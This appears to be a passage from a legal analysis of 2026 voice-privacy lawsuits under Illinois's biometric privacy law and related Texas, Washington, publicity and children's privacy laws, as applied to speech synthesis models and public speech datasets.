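In May 2026, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine proposed class actions over three days in Chicago's federal court against Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Capitol News Illinois called the suits a new frontier for the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which had mostly produced settlements over fingerprint time clocks. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a Chicago television journalist for five decades, and Yohance Lacour, whose podcast won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. Independent musicians had already brought similar claims against Google and two makers of AI music software, Suno and Uncharted Labs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026).

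The *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026), by the plaintiffs' law firm Loevy & Loevy, alleges that a speech synthesis model learns what makes each training voice distinctive, such as its timbre and accent, and stores it in the model's parameters. The plaintiffs argue that this amounts to extracting and keeping a voiceprint, and that publishing the model distributes the voiceprint worldwide. They rely heavily on Nvidia's own descriptions of its models. One of these, Magpie TTS Flow, copies a voice from a five-second sample and, according to its documentation, preserves the speaker's "unique voice audio signature". The plaintiffs want the court to order Nvidia to destroy their voiceprints and either destroy the models or retrain them without the data.

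The plaintiffs allege "on information and belief" that their recordings were in Nvidia's training data, a legal phrase meaning that they believe this but cannot yet prove it. None claims to have found their recording there. Philip Rogers, a retired broadcaster, says that his reports are available online and that an interview with him is on YouTube. The plaintiffs connect this material to Granary, a collection of about a million hours of speech that Nvidia released in August 2025. Granary draws on YODAS, YouTube-Commons, VoxPopuli and LibriLight. The plaintiffs also list LibriTTS and Common Voice, among others, as datasets that Nvidia has acknowledged using.

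The connection to Granary has two weaknesses. First, Nvidia used Granary for its Canary and Parakeet models, which turn speech into text and don't need to reproduce anyone's voice. The plaintiffs' theory fits synthesis models much better, but they say Nvidia has not disclosed most of the data behind those. Second, YODAS includes only videos under a Creative Commons licence, so Rogers' interview could be in that part of Granary only if its uploader chose such a licence. Because the dataset is public, people can search it for the interview. Makers and users of open datasets are therefore easier to sue than companies that disclose nothing.

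It is also doubtful that a model stores individual voiceprints, since VoiceBox could still imitate readers after Kim and colleagues retrained it without those readers' recordings. For the same reason, the plaintiffs could not prove that Nvidia used their recordings simply by getting its software to imitate their voices.

The plaintiffs have a better argument about the steps around training. Software that splits recordings by speaker computes an embedding for each voice. In their complaint, the plaintiffs also cite an Nvidia blog post that describes using speaker verification models, which compare voices, to train Magpie. Those comparisons involve measuring individual speakers, regardless of what the finished model retains.

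The companies' main defence so far is that the plaintiffs have not shown that the companies used their recordings. Apple's lawyers said the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). Meta called the claims incorrect and said it tells people how it uses their data. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that both companies filed motions to dismiss in late July. The companies can also argue that they never identified anyone by voice, an argument Meta has already made in another case.

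Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. In a biometric suit against Amazon Web Services, Bibas (2024, *Memorandum Opinion*) dismissed claims under the Act's retention and profit sections because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The Chicago plaintiffs say their injury includes losing work to synthetic voices. That argument is plausible for a professional narrator but not for a retired nurse, who would have to rely on the loss of control over her data.

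By August the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. In October, Yelovets wrote in *When a voice becomes data* that the allegations were still unproven and that the courts would have to decide whether the data could identify a speaker, whether the company collected or controlled it, and where the conduct took place.

### Identifying someone, or being able to

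*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is the leading ruling on what counts as a voiceprint. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had collected her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Judge Susan Illston let the main claims proceed because a Meta patent on voiceprints was enough, at that stage, to infer that the company might be collecting them. Although Meta's terms specified California law, she applied the Illinois Act, reasoning that Illinois residents would otherwise lose their biometric protection completely, as Courthouse News reported.

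Later that year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided a similar case about faces. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him, and the site's tagging feature computed a "face signature" from them. According to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Holds Face Signatures Used for Photo Tag Suggestions*, the court upheld judgment for Meta because there was no real dispute that these signatures could not identify anyone, so they were not biometric identifiers. But it also approved a decision from Illinois that the Act applies to a company that could use face scans to identify people, even if it does not.

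Both sides in Delgado's case relied on that judgment, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in 2025. In May 2026 Illston refused to give Meta summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. She wrote that the question was not whether Meta had used the recordings to identify Delgado, because "BIPA applies if it could." Delgado had presented evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and by probabilistic matching. Meta argued that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a person submits a voice sample under their name. Illston rejected that argument but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

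The ruling left open whether Meta can identify Delgado by voice, which MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) describes as a disputed question of fact that a trial would have to settle. Meta asked permission to appeal immediately, arguing that a recording should not count as a voiceprint merely because a company could convert it into other data that might identify the speaker (MLex, *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). Illston refused in July because she thought the Ninth Circuit had already set the standard.

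Meta's objection is serious because anyone who holds a recording can compute an embedding from it with free software, so a broad version of the capability test would treat every voicemail as a voiceprint. That result is hard to reconcile with a law that lists voiceprints but doesn't mention recordings. Delgado can reply that the words "used to identify" appear only in the definition of biometric information, and that the definition of an identifier requires no particular use. The Act's purpose also supports Delgado, since a person whose voiceprint leaks is exposed whether or not the company that collected it ever ran a search. A sensible middle position would cover a measurement of the voice, but not a recording alone, and only if the holder could realistically link that measurement to a name.

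In a separate case, a federal judge in California dismissed a Facebook user's voiceprint suit against Meta in September 2026. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the user had agreed to let Meta use his personal data when he opened his account. Speakers in a scraped dataset have made no such agreement with the laboratory, so it could not use this defence. Kimery's (2026) *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* reports that the Delgado case is continuing.

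### What the Act means for a public dataset

If the Act covers only measurements used to identify people, most makers of speech datasets face little legal risk under it. Emilia's software discards its embeddings, and LAION used Emolia's for balancing. The Act would apply mainly to a later user who loaded the embeddings into a voice search service, or perhaps to one who followed LAION's advice to group an unknown speaker's clips.

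If the Act also covers measurements that could identify someone, Emolia carries much more legal risk, because LAION published an embedding with every clip and compares timbre to a fingerprint. Releasing the embeddings for free would not avoid the Act, which restricts giving voiceprints away as well as selling them. Even creating Emilia's temporary embeddings might count as collecting voiceprints, and releasing only URLs would not avoid that problem if the laboratory had already measured the voices.

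LAION could still cite the Zellmer decision in its defense under the capability test, because LAION has no user accounts to match against the voices and the nurse's clip carries only a number. But Emilia's source addresses are public, and the page for the nurse's episode names her. Illston's ruling leaves open whether a dataset maker "could" identify someone if that requires other people's data, and how reliable the match must be. In the earlier example of a search through a million voices, about one match in a hundred was correct. A court might not call that identification, but it might if the searcher had several clips and a list of likely episodes.

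The potential damages are large compared with a laboratory's budget. If a dataset contained 10,000 identifiable Illinois speakers, one negligent violation for each would cost $10 million. The Chicago plaintiffs cite an April 2026 decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago to argue that the amended Act still allows separate damages for each of its five duties. If they are right, the total could reach $50 million, or $250 million for reckless violations. Judges have discretion to award less.

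The Act does not apply to many universities, so they would owe nothing. It excludes state and local government agencies, very probably including public universities in Illinois. It also excludes financial institutions subject to a federal banking privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Federal judges have dismissed biometric suits against Northwestern, DePaul and Bradley, three private universities in Illinois, because universities that handle student loans are subject to that law. Most of those cases concerned software for supervising online exams, but the exemption covers the whole institution, so it should also protect a speech laboratory.

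A university's exemption does not pass to anyone who downloads its data. A start-up that trains on the clips, a company that hosts them and a non-profit such as LAION are all private entities under the Act. An American university could therefore lawfully publish embeddings that a company in Chicago would need thousands of written releases to use. Neither exemption seems to cover a Chinese university such as the one that led the work on Emilia.

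Foreign dataset makers may instead have a defense based on location. Illinois courts apply the Act only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois. The Chicago plaintiffs argue that their case qualifies because they spoke in Illinois, their recordings were publicly linked to the state, and Nvidia sells its products there. A laboratory in Shenzhen that sells nothing in Illinois would have a strong answer to this argument, and an Illinois court might also lack jurisdiction over it.

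### Voices that listeners recognise

Publicity law bars companies from using a person's identity commercially without permission. In Illinois, identity includes any attribute, such as a voice, by which an ordinary listener would recognise the person. Publicity law therefore suits well-known broadcasters much better than most people in a speech dataset. Biometric law covers what software can measure, so it can protect a speaker whom no member of the public would recognise. The Chicago plaintiffs have made claims under both publicity and biometric law.

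David Greene, a former host on the public radio network NPR, is suing Google in a California court over a synthetic voice in NotebookLM, a tool that can turn a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two AI hosts. Greene alleges that the male host's voice is a copy of his. Google says it hired a professional actor for the voice. Greene's evidence includes a software comparison that gave 53 to 60 per cent confidence that Google had trained on his voice, which is weak support by itself.

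Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that in October 2026 the judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint would fail even if everything in it were true. Google must now answer the claims, but the judge has not decided whether the voice is Greene's.

Greene may have a case even if an actor did record the voice. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the singer Bette Midler after Ford's advertising agency hired somebody to imitate her in a commercial. The court held that California law protects a distinctive, widely known voice against deliberate imitation to sell a product. Greene would have to show that his voice is well known and that Google meant to imitate it. The nurse could not use this rule, because few people know her voice.

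New York's law is more useful to people who are not famous. Clients on the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, $1,200 and $400 to record scripts. The actors allege that the clients worked for Lovo, which sells synthetic voices, and said the recordings were for academic research or internal tests. Lovo then offered copies of their voices to its customers under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let them proceed under New York's civil rights law, which forbids using a living person's voice for trade without written consent. Their claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices also survived.

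The ruling is only preliminary, but it shows that permission to record a voice for one purpose need not cover cloning it for another. The ruling matters for a dataset speaker if a company picks their clip and sells a recognisable copy of their voice. LAION's public browser for Emolia-Balanced makes it easier to pick out a clip. The speaker's claim would be against that company. A claim would be much harder to bring against the dataset maker, who has sold nobody's voice, or against a firm whose general model learned a little from each of millions of clips. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 goes further by targeting software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission, but a general cloning tool probably falls outside it.

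### Texas and Washington

Texas and Washington each regulate voiceprints, but their rules on public recordings and AI training differ considerably from those of Illinois.

| Law | How it treats a voice measurement | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Covers voiceprints; courts ask whether the data could identify someone | The person |
| Texas, 2009, amended from 2026 | Covers voiceprints, but exempts AI training unless a system serves to identify a specific person | State attorney general |
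| Washington, 2017 | Excludes audio recordings and data generated from them | State attorney general |
| Washington, 2023 | Covers voice recordings from which software can extract an identifying template | The person or the attorney general |

Texas requires notice and consent before a company captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, with penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation. The state has enforced the law against Meta, which paid $1.4 billion (Loevy & Loevy, *Meta BIPA Complaint*, 2026), and Google, which paid $1.375 billion to settle claims that included biometric ones (Loevy & Loevy, *Google BIPA Complaint*, 2026). Since January 2026, however, an amendment exempting AI training has protected most speech datasets. Under the same amendment, a recording's presence on the internet does not amount to consent unless the person in it made it public. The Creative Commons licences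 do not make this distinction between uploader and speaker.

Washington's 2017 law hardly affects datasets because it excludes data generated from audio recordings, which includes speaker embeddings. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is mainly meant to protect health information, but its definition of biometric data covers voice recordings themselves if software could extract an identifying template from them. The act requires consent for most collection and does not treat biometric data as public information if a business collected it without consent. It exempts public-interest research that an ethics board approves and monitors, so a university team that had gone to its board would be much safer than one that relied on the usual exemption for public data.

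### Children's voices

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Under the Federal Trade Commission's rule, recordings of a child's voice have counted as personal information since 2013. In 2025 the Commission added voiceprints and other biometric identifiers that can be used for automated recognition, and companies had to comply by April 2026. It dropped a proposal to cover all data derived from a child's voice, so an emotion score would not count as a biometric identifier under the rule.

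COPPA applies to services aimed at children and to those that know they are collecting data from a child. Loevy & Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) mentions that Amazon agreed in 2023 to a $25 million penalty over children's voice recordings from Alexa. A laboratory that downloads a family video from YouTube collects nothing directly from the child and normally runs no service that children use. COPPA therefore probably doesn't protect a child whose parents posted the video, even if a classifier has tagged the voice as a child's.

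An app that recorded children and gave the audio to a dataset maker would be covered. The Commission considers AI training separate from the service a child signed up for, so the app would need the parents' specific consent to share the recordings for training.
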